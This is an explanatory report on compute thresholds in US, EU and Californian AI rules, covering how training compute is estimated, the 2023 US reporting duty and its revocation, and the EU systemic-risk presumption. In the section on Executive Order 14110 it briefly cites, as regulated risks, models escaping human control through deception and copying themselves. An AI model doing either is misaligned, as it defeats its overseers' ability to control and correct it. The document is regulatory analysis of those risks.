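# Compute Thresholds in Frontier AI Rules: The United States, the European Union and California

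## What a compute threshold is and how training compute is estimated

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, set in a law or regulation. When training an AI model takes more operations than that, legal duties apply to the model or the company that trains it. Governments began setting these thresholds in 2023 to identify the few most capable AI models, which they wanted to regulate. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set it at 10^25. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, set it at 10^26, the same as Biden's order.

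### Operations and powers of ten

An operation is one arithmetic step that a chip performs, such as a multiplication or an addition. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, a form of scientific notation for computers, so engineers usually call an operation a FLOP, short for floating-point operation.

An AI model is mostly a long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model data (for a language model, text cut into word fragments called tokens) and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the data better. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes.

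Total training compute is easy to confuse with speed, because chip makers advertise operations per second and the abbreviation is nearly the same. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold, which is why developers train on thousands of chips at once. Executive Order 14110 set thresholds for both total compute and speed. *The AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists them as 10^26 total operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster running at exactly that speed without interruption would reach the model threshold in about eleven and a half days.

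The European threshold is 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Each step in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so the Californian threshold of 10^26 is ten times as high. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations. The European threshold is about 32 times that figure, and the Californian threshold about 318 times.

### Trigger and duty

Every rule based on a compute threshold has a trigger and a duty. The trigger is what makes the rule apply, in this case crossing the threshold. The duty is what the developer must then do.

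Rules with the same compute threshold can impose different duties. Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 both use 10^26 operations, but the order required developers to report to the federal government, while SB 53 requires them to publish documents. In the EU, exceeding the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the developer disproves it, and the duties follow from that conclusion.

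Distinguishing the trigger from the duty also helps sort out complaints about thresholds. Someone who thinks 10^26 covers the wrong models objects to the trigger, and a different number or measure might resolve that. Changing the number won't satisfy someone who thinks published safety plans achieve very little, because that person objects to the duty.

The two parts constrain each other, though. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure of risk should trigger only inexpensive, provisional duties and that, other things equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold. They point to older rules that work this way, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose to society. Having that many users makes a platform big enough to be worth checking, but doesn't show that it is harmful.

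### One model, two estimates

Heim and Koessler note that there is no standardised method for measuring training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a widely used database of AI models, describes two main ways to estimate it. One calculates the number of operations from the model's design and training data. The other starts from the chips used and how long they ran. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good test case because Meta published the inputs for both.

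**Counting the operations.** For a standard language model the rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a single token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

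6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The paper reports the same figure. Meta very likely calculated it with the same formula, so the match confirms little more than the inputs.

The formula is slightly imprecise. NVIDIA's benchmarking page for this model lists 2.17 × 10^16 operations per training sequence. If the sequence is 8,192 tokens long, as in the page's examples, that is 2.65 × 10^12 operations per token, compared with 2.43 × 10^12 from the formula. The difference is likely due to attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others. Attention takes more operations as the text gets longer, and the formula leaves it out. Over the whole training run, NVIDIA's figure implies about 4.1 × 10^25 operations, 9 percent more than the formula gives.

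Much larger errors are possible with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The formula should count only the parameters that are active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^24, well below the European threshold. Using all 400 billion by mistake gives 4.1 × 10^25, well above it.

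**Counting the chip-hours.** The hardware method multiplies:

chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run actually gets out of it. It always falls well short of 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, gives 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip for the 405B model. (The card's 39.3 million is the total for all three sizes.) The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second in the number format that Meta used. So:

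30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 at full speed

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 1.1 × 10^26 ≈ 35 percent utilisation

The 35 percent figure falls within the 30 to 50 percent range that Epoch AI gives as typical for large runs. Meta's paper reports 41 percent for the main configuration of about 16,000 chips while it was running, with more than 90 percent of the elapsed time going to useful training. Most of the remaining time went to breakdowns and restarts, and the team logged 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch. Multiplying 41 percent by 90 percent gives 37 percent, which puts the hardware estimate at about 4.1 × 10^25, within 7 percent of the rule of thumb and almost equal to NVIDIA's more detailed count.

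The two methods are less independent than their agreement suggests. Engineers measure utilisation by counting the model's operations and dividing by the number the chips could have done at peak, so the hardware method already relies on the counting method. Chip-hours alone give only an upper limit, which for Llama 3.1 405B is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, whatever the model's design. That limit is just above the American and Californian thresholds, so an estimate that ignored utilisation would wrongly place the model above both.

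Advertised peak speeds can also mislead. An early H100 datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024) lists roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second in this format. According to a footnote, that figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and the speed without it is half. Morrison Foerster's lawyers used the higher figure to convert the executive order's cluster threshold into a number of chips, and arrived at around 50,000 H100s. The lower figure gives about 101,000.

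This imprecision hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, since every sensible estimate is more than three times the European threshold and less than 60 percent of the Californian one. It does matter for a model close to a threshold. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models describe both methods in an annex, and according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, developers may use either as long as the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that knew its chip-hours but assumed 50 percent utilisation would have overstated the compute of the Llama run by about 45 percent, so it has to measure utilisation.

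Outsiders can estimate training compute much less precisely than developers can. Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be, from a factor of 3 to a factor of 31 in either direction. GPT-4 has the weakest grade because OpenAI did not publish these details and the estimate relies on second-hand reports. With that much uncertainty, an estimate of 3 × 10^25 could mean anything from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26, a range that includes both legal thresholds. So a developer can usually tell which side of a threshold it is on, but the public often can't unless the developer tells them.

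### The case for regulating by training compute

Heim and Koessler, who wrote from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the first full statement of the case for compute thresholds. They list six useful features of training compute. Put as an argument, it runs like this:

1. **The number is available early.** A developer knows it before release and can estimate it before training begins. The Llama run shows how: Meta's team took a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations and used scaling laws, which are curves fitted to smaller runs, to choose the size of the model. The curves suggested 402 billion parameters, and the team settled on 405 billion. Early knowledge matters because some precautions, such as guarding the model against theft, have to start while training is still under way.
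2. **It can be measured and checked.** Training compute is a single number that costs little to work out. A cloud company that rents out the chips can verify it without seeing the developer's data or designs.
3. **It tracks capability, and through capability, risk.** More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with better performance on real tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails in heavy use.
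4. **It is hard to game.** With methods held fixed, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the line gets a weaker model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, since a developer might lower the score and leave the model about as capable as before.
5. **It tracks cost, so it spares small developers.** Heim and Koessler put the price of the chips at about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. Start-ups and university groups rarely have that kind of money.

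They therefore conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold as an initial filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and closer study of the model, and the model's safeguards should then depend on tests of what it can do.

The figures in the fifth premise look low. Heim and Koessler assumed that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At that rate, Meta's 30.84 million hours cost about $55 million, and scaling the run up to 10^26 operations brings the cost to nearly $150 million, twice their figure. The correction helps their argument because it makes a run of that size harder for a small company to afford. Their other caveat weakens the argument, because they cite research in which the computation a dollar buys doubled roughly every two years, so more companies can afford to reach a fixed threshold as time passes.

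The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The others make training compute convenient to regulate, but that would be useless if compute had nothing to do with danger. Heim and Koessler call this premise the most important of their claims and perhaps the most controversial, and they cite a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker that disputes it. They also acknowledge that each step from compute to error to capability to risk is an imperfect correlation, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

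They think estimates of risk and tests of capability would be better guides than compute, but they defend compute because both are harder to obtain and neither is ready early enough to decide which models deserve attention. The European Commission reasons similarly. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, another law firm's note, quotes it as calling training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and reports that it still considers compute the most appropriate criterion for now. The Commission was discussing a lower threshold, 10^23, which helps it decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

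The argument for using a compute threshold as a rough filter therefore depends on the duty staying modest. It supports requiring developers to notify a regulator and test the model, but gives much less support to a ban, or to an expensive safeguard based on the compute figure alone.

### The three rules side by side

The American entry in the table below follows Morrison Foerster's summary of the order. The European number comes from the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, and the enforcement dates come from PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Californian duties come from *California's SB 53*, a guide to the statute by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

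| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| **Date** | Signed 30 October 2023 | Adopted 2024; duties for general-purpose models began 2 August 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| **Legal form** | Presidential order relying on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 | Regulation that binds all member states | State statute |
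| **What crossing the line triggers** | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and the results of safety tests | A rebuttable presumption of systemic risk; notice to the Commission within two weeks; duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | A public report before release and reports of critical safety incidents; developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
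| **Status in late 2026** | No legal force since January 2025 | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply | In force since 1 January 2026 |

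## The American reporting duty of 2023 and its revocation

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 applied to private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government. Commerce met that deadline with a mandatory survey but never finished the regulation that would have made reporting routine. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

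### What companies had to report

The Federal Register published the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2(a) contains two reporting duties, one for AI models and one for computing clusters.

The duty for models applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities; and escaping human control through deception.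 A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to keep users from exploiting these capabilities.

Companies building these models had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected those runs against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which are what a thief would need to run a copy), and how the company guarded them;
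- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report test results only if they had run tests covering biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, or a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2(a) did not let the government block a model or delay its release.

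Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

All this left the question of which models and clusters counted. The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, and nobody knows that for certain before training it. Biden therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and to update them regularly. Until she did, these interim thresholds applied:

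- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations of training compute;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took;
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in machines that sit in one data centre and share a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

At the 35 percent utilisation of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a cluster at the reporting threshold would need about 33 days to perform 10^26 operations, the general threshold for reporting a model. Because companies also had to report clusters, the government would know where the machines were before training began.

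The biological threshold can cover models that fall outside the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster noted that the order does not list being such a model as a condition for crossing a threshold, and suggested this was probably because any model above a threshold must be one. That is a fair assumption for a huge language model. But a model trained mostly on DNA has not learned from "broad data", as the definition requires, and it may have far fewer than the required tens of billions of parameters.

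Section 4.2(c) required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer that used their machines for a training run above 10^26 operations. Biden based that section on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the legal dispute described below did not concern it.

### Why 10^26

The threshold was meant to exclude all existing models. According to a *Time* report cited by Morrison Foerster, a Biden administration official said at a briefing that current models would fall below it and that the next generation of leading models would probably exceed it.

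Outsiders couldn't check this precisely, because neither OpenAI nor Google had disclosed how much compute its best model took. A January 2024 news story, carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review as *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, cites a Congressional Research Service report suggesting that 10^26 was slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-4. No model was publicly known to exceed the threshold in October 2023, and the official's remark suggests that the government knew of none either. This had barely changed eleven months later, when Commerce wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, reached a little over a third of the threshold.

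Setting the threshold above every existing model made sense because the reporting duty applied to plans for new ones. If the estimates were right, OpenAI did not have to report on GPT-4, but it would have to report as soon as it began preparing a successor above the threshold.

The same news story quotes people who disagreed about this approach. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that a model can be dangerous without passing a compute threshold. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, thought the requirement was proportionate, given that companies were spending billions on training and their own chief executives were warning about superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, because Hammond's point is that the trigger would miss some dangerous models, while Hendrycks was defending a fairly light duty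 on the models it did catch.

### The Defense Production Act

A president's order can create legal duties for private companies only if it rests on a power that comes from the Constitution or from Congress. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 because of the Korean War and has reauthorised more than fifty times.

Section 4.2 relied on section 705 of the act, an information-gathering power in Title VII. It did not use the act's best-known part, Title I, which lets the government have its orders filled first and which Trump used in 2020 to get ventilators made. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from any person, require reports and inspect records, as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. Congress added that this "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies" of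 how well American industry can support the national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, regularly uses the power to survey defence suppliers about matters such as employment, supply chains and finances.

The bureau made its legal case in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that the defence industry will need more general models to stay competitive because they could make its products much better. To make sure the industry can get these models, the government has to know which companies are building them and whether further development needs support. It also has to know whether the models are reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and secure enough that an enemy couldn't disable them.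 Finally, it needs to see the results of dangerous-capability tests so that it can prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use the same models to develop weapons.

The fullest argument against this is in *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that section 705 is worded broadly, but points out that the president may use it only to administer the act, which is about supplying the national defence. Congress defined "national defense" as military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, critical infrastructure and a few related activities. Presidents have generally used the act when something physical was scarce or at risk, from minerals in the Cold War to masks and vaccines in the pandemic, and AI was not scarce. Mehra thinks the reports would mostly have helped the government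 design future AI regulation, which is a job for Congress. She adds that a court might have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress handed over a power of great economic or political significance without saying so clearly.

Part of Mehra's evidence that the reporting duty had little to do with defence is weaker than it looks. She quotes the order's aims of labelling AI-generated content and preventing fraud, discrimination and job losses, but those passages come from its opening sections on purpose and principles. Section 4.2 has its own stated purpose, to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. Most of the information it covers concerns weapons, hacking and theft.

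Her argument that a supply statute is a poor fit for a safety policy is stronger. Test results on whether a model can copy itself are of little use in judging whether a missile manufacturer can buy the AI it needs. A judge could reasonably have concluded that the government wanted to monitor dangerous AI and had picked the nearest available statute.

Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative advocacy group, also objected that the reporting duty was open-ended, complaining of "ongoing and indefinite" reporting under what it regarded as emergency powers. Section 705 mentions requiring reports and record-keeping, which suggests more than a single questionnaire. But the example Congress gave was an industry study, and studies normally end. A one-off survey of AI companies looks like an ordinary use of the power, even if some of the questions were new. A permanent quarterly duty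 stretches the power further and would have been easier to attack in court.

Mehra's proposals show that the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. She thinks it is reasonable to expect courts to defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a defense against foreign adversaries. Section 4.2 required something similar, so much of her objection is to how Biden justified the duty.

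No court appears to have ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. It came up again in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against the AI company Anthropic. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, concluded that Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all. It also described using Title I, the power Hegseth probably had in mind, as an enormous escalation from asking for information.

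### The survey of January 2024

The bureau sent its first information requests on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. The requests were a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, described the survey at Stanford's Hoover Institution, apparently on the same day. She said companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. Her description was broader than the order, which covered only models above the thresholds. The following week, Fox News reported a White House statement that the government had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers to report.

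AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), which summarises Politico reporting, describes tech lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists attacking Biden's use of emergency powers just before the first deadlines. At a U.S. House hearing, one member complained that Congress had chosen not to authorise the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and that Biden was using the act to do so anyway.

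According to the government, companies reported. The bureau wrote in September 2024 that it had collected the information through the survey. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a fact sheet for the order's first anniversary, says that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large clusters. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) uses almost identical words, so it adds little independent support.

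These reports were compulsory responses to a survey under the Defense Production Act. The bureau did not need a new regulation to require them because it already had a survey programme and rules for it.

None of these documents names a company or gives the number that replied. The act generally prohibits the government from publishing what companies tell it in such surveys. *AI disclosures* (Holmes, 2024), a freedom of information request from July 2024, asked for the reports of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company that had filed. NIST replied, but no company's report seems to have become public as a result.

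The bureau's only indication of the numbers was its September 2024 estimate that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The lower bound of zero is odd because the bureau had run the survey months earlier. It may have been protecting confidential answers, or most of what it received may have concerned plans or clusters still under construction, which a company had to report before it crossed any threshold.

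### The proposed rule of September 2024

Because a survey gives the government only one set of answers, the bureau proposed a regulation to keep the information current. It announced the proposal on 9 September 2024 and accepted public comments until 11 October.

Each quarter, a company would have to email the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or if it planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped these activities would still have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing to report, until it had done so seven quarters in a row.

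The proposal covered any American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, as well as anyone located in the United States. Its definition of a company was wide enough to include universities and research centres. It also departed from the order in several ways:

| | Executive Order 14110 (interim conditions) | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| **General models** | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
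| **Biological models** | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| **Cluster speed** | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| **Cluster network** | Over 100 gigabits per second, within one data centre | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no limit on location |
| **Timing** | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly, looking six months ahead |
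| **Subjects** | Training, model weights, red-team results | The same, plus other information on safety, reliability or national security risks |

Requiring a faster network would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the single data centre requirement would have included machines that a company had spread over several sites and linked with fast connections. The words "without sparsity" meant that companies were to count a chip's lower speed, not the higher one that Morrison Foerster's lawyers had used.

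The switch from a model to a training run could also have mattered, because it left unclear whether a developer that trained one model in several smaller runs had to add up their compute. The fourth subject gave the bureau a good deal of freedom, because its questions had to cover the listed topics but "may not be limited to" them.

Morrison Foerster's lawyers had expected Commerce to replace the interim numbers soon, but nearly a year after the order the bureau kept the general model threshold at 10^26. The bureau said it would update the thresholds as technology advanced, and that this might limit how many companies had to report.

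Most of the business comments were about workload. SIIA (2024), the software industry's trade association, supported the order's broad aims but said quarterly reports would impose "significant operational burdens" on developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw insufficient justification for quarterly reporting and suggested annual reports.

The bureau estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work, at companies whose training runs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The estimate could easily be too low, since the bureau had not fixed its list of questions, but even ten times as many hours would cost little compared with the training. That makes it less likely that companies would have built models just under the threshold to avoid the burden,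 as Morrison Foerster's lawyers predicted they would. Keeping sensitive information from the government, which the lawyers also mention, would have been a stronger motive.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) criticised the use of compute thresholds to trigger reporting and asked the bureau to adjust the reporting for open-source models so that the rule wouldn't put them at a disadvantage. Americans for Prosperity Foundation wanted the bureau to withdraw the rule.

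AI safety groups wanted more than the proposed rule required. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, recommended broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees to pass information to the government, and a registry to track large collections of chips. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* welcomed the proposal because it would let the government see whether companies were testing their models before release, but warned that reporting alone doesn't make a company act responsibly.

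The comment period for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) closed 101 days before the change of president, and the bureau did not issue a final rule in that time. In February 2026 an automated tracker of federal rules still listed the rule as a proposal.

### The revocation

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a list of Biden's orders. Executive Order 14110 was among them (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

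The instruction to collect reports and the interim thresholds both ended that day. Since the bureau had never finished its rule, no regulation kept the duty in force. If the rule had been final, the administration would have needed a further step to remove it, usually another round of public notice and comment.

Commerce kept the underlying power after the revocation, because Section 705 is part of a statute and the department holds its authority through an older order, Executive Order 13603 of 2012. It could still have sent AI companies a survey on 21 January 2025, but the president no longer required it to.

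Revoking an order also doesn't automatically undo what agencies have done under it. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179 (reprinted by CustomsMobile), Trump told officials to review those actions and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his new AI policy. Where an agency couldn't finish this immediately, it had to grant companies every available exemption in the meantime.

In 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. By that autumn it had completed its first test of an unreleased model. Because these agreements were voluntary, the revocation of the reporting duty did not end them. The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

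The agreements gave the government more than section 4.2 had in one respect, because its own staff could test a model instead of reading the developer's account of its tests. But they covered two companies, whereas the order had covered every company above the thresholds. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the agreements didn't provide for making test results public. They also didn't replace the early information Commerce had been able to demand about training plans, the security of model weights and the location of large clusters.

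Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 also relies on voluntary cooperation and selects models by a classified test of their cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), he had not invoked the Defense Production Act as of July, though AI companies faced considerable pressure to cooperate.

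## The European Union's presumption of systemic risk

The EU AI Act covers all general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. It places extra safety duties on developers of the most capable ones, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The category depends on a model's capabilities, and training compute serves as evidence of them. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the law presumes it is capable enough to qualify unless its developer shows otherwise.

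### The test in Article 51

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

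A regulator applying that test directly would have to decide how to measure capabilities and which models count as the most advanced. The 10^25 presumption lets the Commission start without deciding either.

The number and the test change in different ways, though. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the level that counts as high-impact rises as models improve, and the Commission does not tie it to any fixed standard. The number stays at 10^25 until someone amends it. So a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations could have been among the best in the world in 2023 and far behind in 2026, and the law would presume the same thing about it in both years. (The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement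 on them.)

Article 51 also refers to evaluating models with indicators and benchmarks. The Commission was supposed to specify these in later legislation. Until it does, only two events oblige a developer to notify the Commission under the guidelines: crossing 10^25 operations, or making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. In practice, then, classification depends almost entirely on compute, although the legal test is about capability. A developer whose model matched the leading ones using 5 × 10^24 operations might well meet the legal definition, but it would have no official way to check and would not be presumed to meet it.

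### Why the number is 10^25

Negotiators from the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission agreed on the content of the Act in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed his order. Parliament had wanted binding duties for all foundation models, the large models that other software builds on. France, Germany and Italy had argued in November for codes of conduct instead. The compromise set documentation and copyright duties for every general-purpose model and added safety duties for the few most capable ones, so the negotiators needed a criterion to separate the two tiers.

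That purpose largely explains why the European number is a tenth of the American one. The White House wanted advance notice of the next generation of models, so it chose a number above everything that existed. The European category covers models that match the most advanced ones, so a threshold that no model had reached would have left it empty, apart from any models the Commission designated individually. In its questions and answers on the Act, the Commission said that 10^25 captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

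The EU set a much lower compute threshold than Biden's executive order and attached much heavier duties to it, the reverse of what Heim and Koessler recommend. Developers' right to contest the presumption of systemic risk partly makes up for this, at least in principle.

### Notifying the Commission

*Article 52* of the Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will.

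Developers must notify the Commission once they learn that a model will cross the threshold, so notice will often come before the model exists. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total at that stage and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25. A developer whose estimate is lower has to keep monitoring its compute throughout training and any further development of the model, in case the total crosses the threshold.

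Meta planned the training run for Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The run took 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 80 days on 16,000 chips. A company starting the same run today would have to notify the Commission no later than two weeks after starting, which would give it more than two months' warning before training ended.

In a short notification, the developer gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains its method, including any approximations. Unlike the American questions, the notification does not cover security against theft or the ownership of model weights.

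It remains unclear how sure a developer must be before it "knows" that it will cross the threshold. The guidelines refer to what a developer can reasonably foresee. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that the duty should arise when a company commits resources to the main training run, and asked for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable certainty.

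### What a rebuttal must show

A developer can argue, in the same notification, that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally", and the developer must base its argument on the model's "specific characteristics".

The more promising argument against the presumption is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Systemic risk is by definition specific to those capabilities, so a model without them can't present it. The developer bears the burden of proof. It should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, the tools it will use and how much text it can process at once. The Commission then decides whether the arguments are well enough substantiated to "manifestly"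 call the presumption into question. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

A company that uses 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 2026 to train a model that scores well below the leaders would have a good case for rebutting the presumption, because its compute is barely over the threshold. A company that uses 2 × 10^26 operations, twenty times the threshold, would need a very convincing explanation of why its model was mediocre.

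The other argument is that the model has high-impact capabilities but still presents no systemic risk. This looks much harder to win. The guidelines exclude the most obvious version, that the developer has installed safeguards or plans to. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still has risks that someone must keep assessing and reducing. The developer can use those safeguards only to meet its duties once its model is classified as having systemic risk. The guidelines give no example of an argument of this kind that would succeed.

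Either argument is awkward to make because notice often comes before training. A developer may have to describe the weaknesses of a model it hasn't built, using forecasts from smaller runs. The Commission accepts such forecasts, but it can reverse its decision if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to be wrong. In both cases the developer has to notify the Commission again.

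Filing arguments doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a company with a good case could spend months complying before the Commission lifts the duties. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. It must also give reasons for its final decision.

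### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also put a model in the category whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* identifies the panel's lead adviser as the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for this decision:

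- the number of parameters;
- the size or quality of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, for example text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
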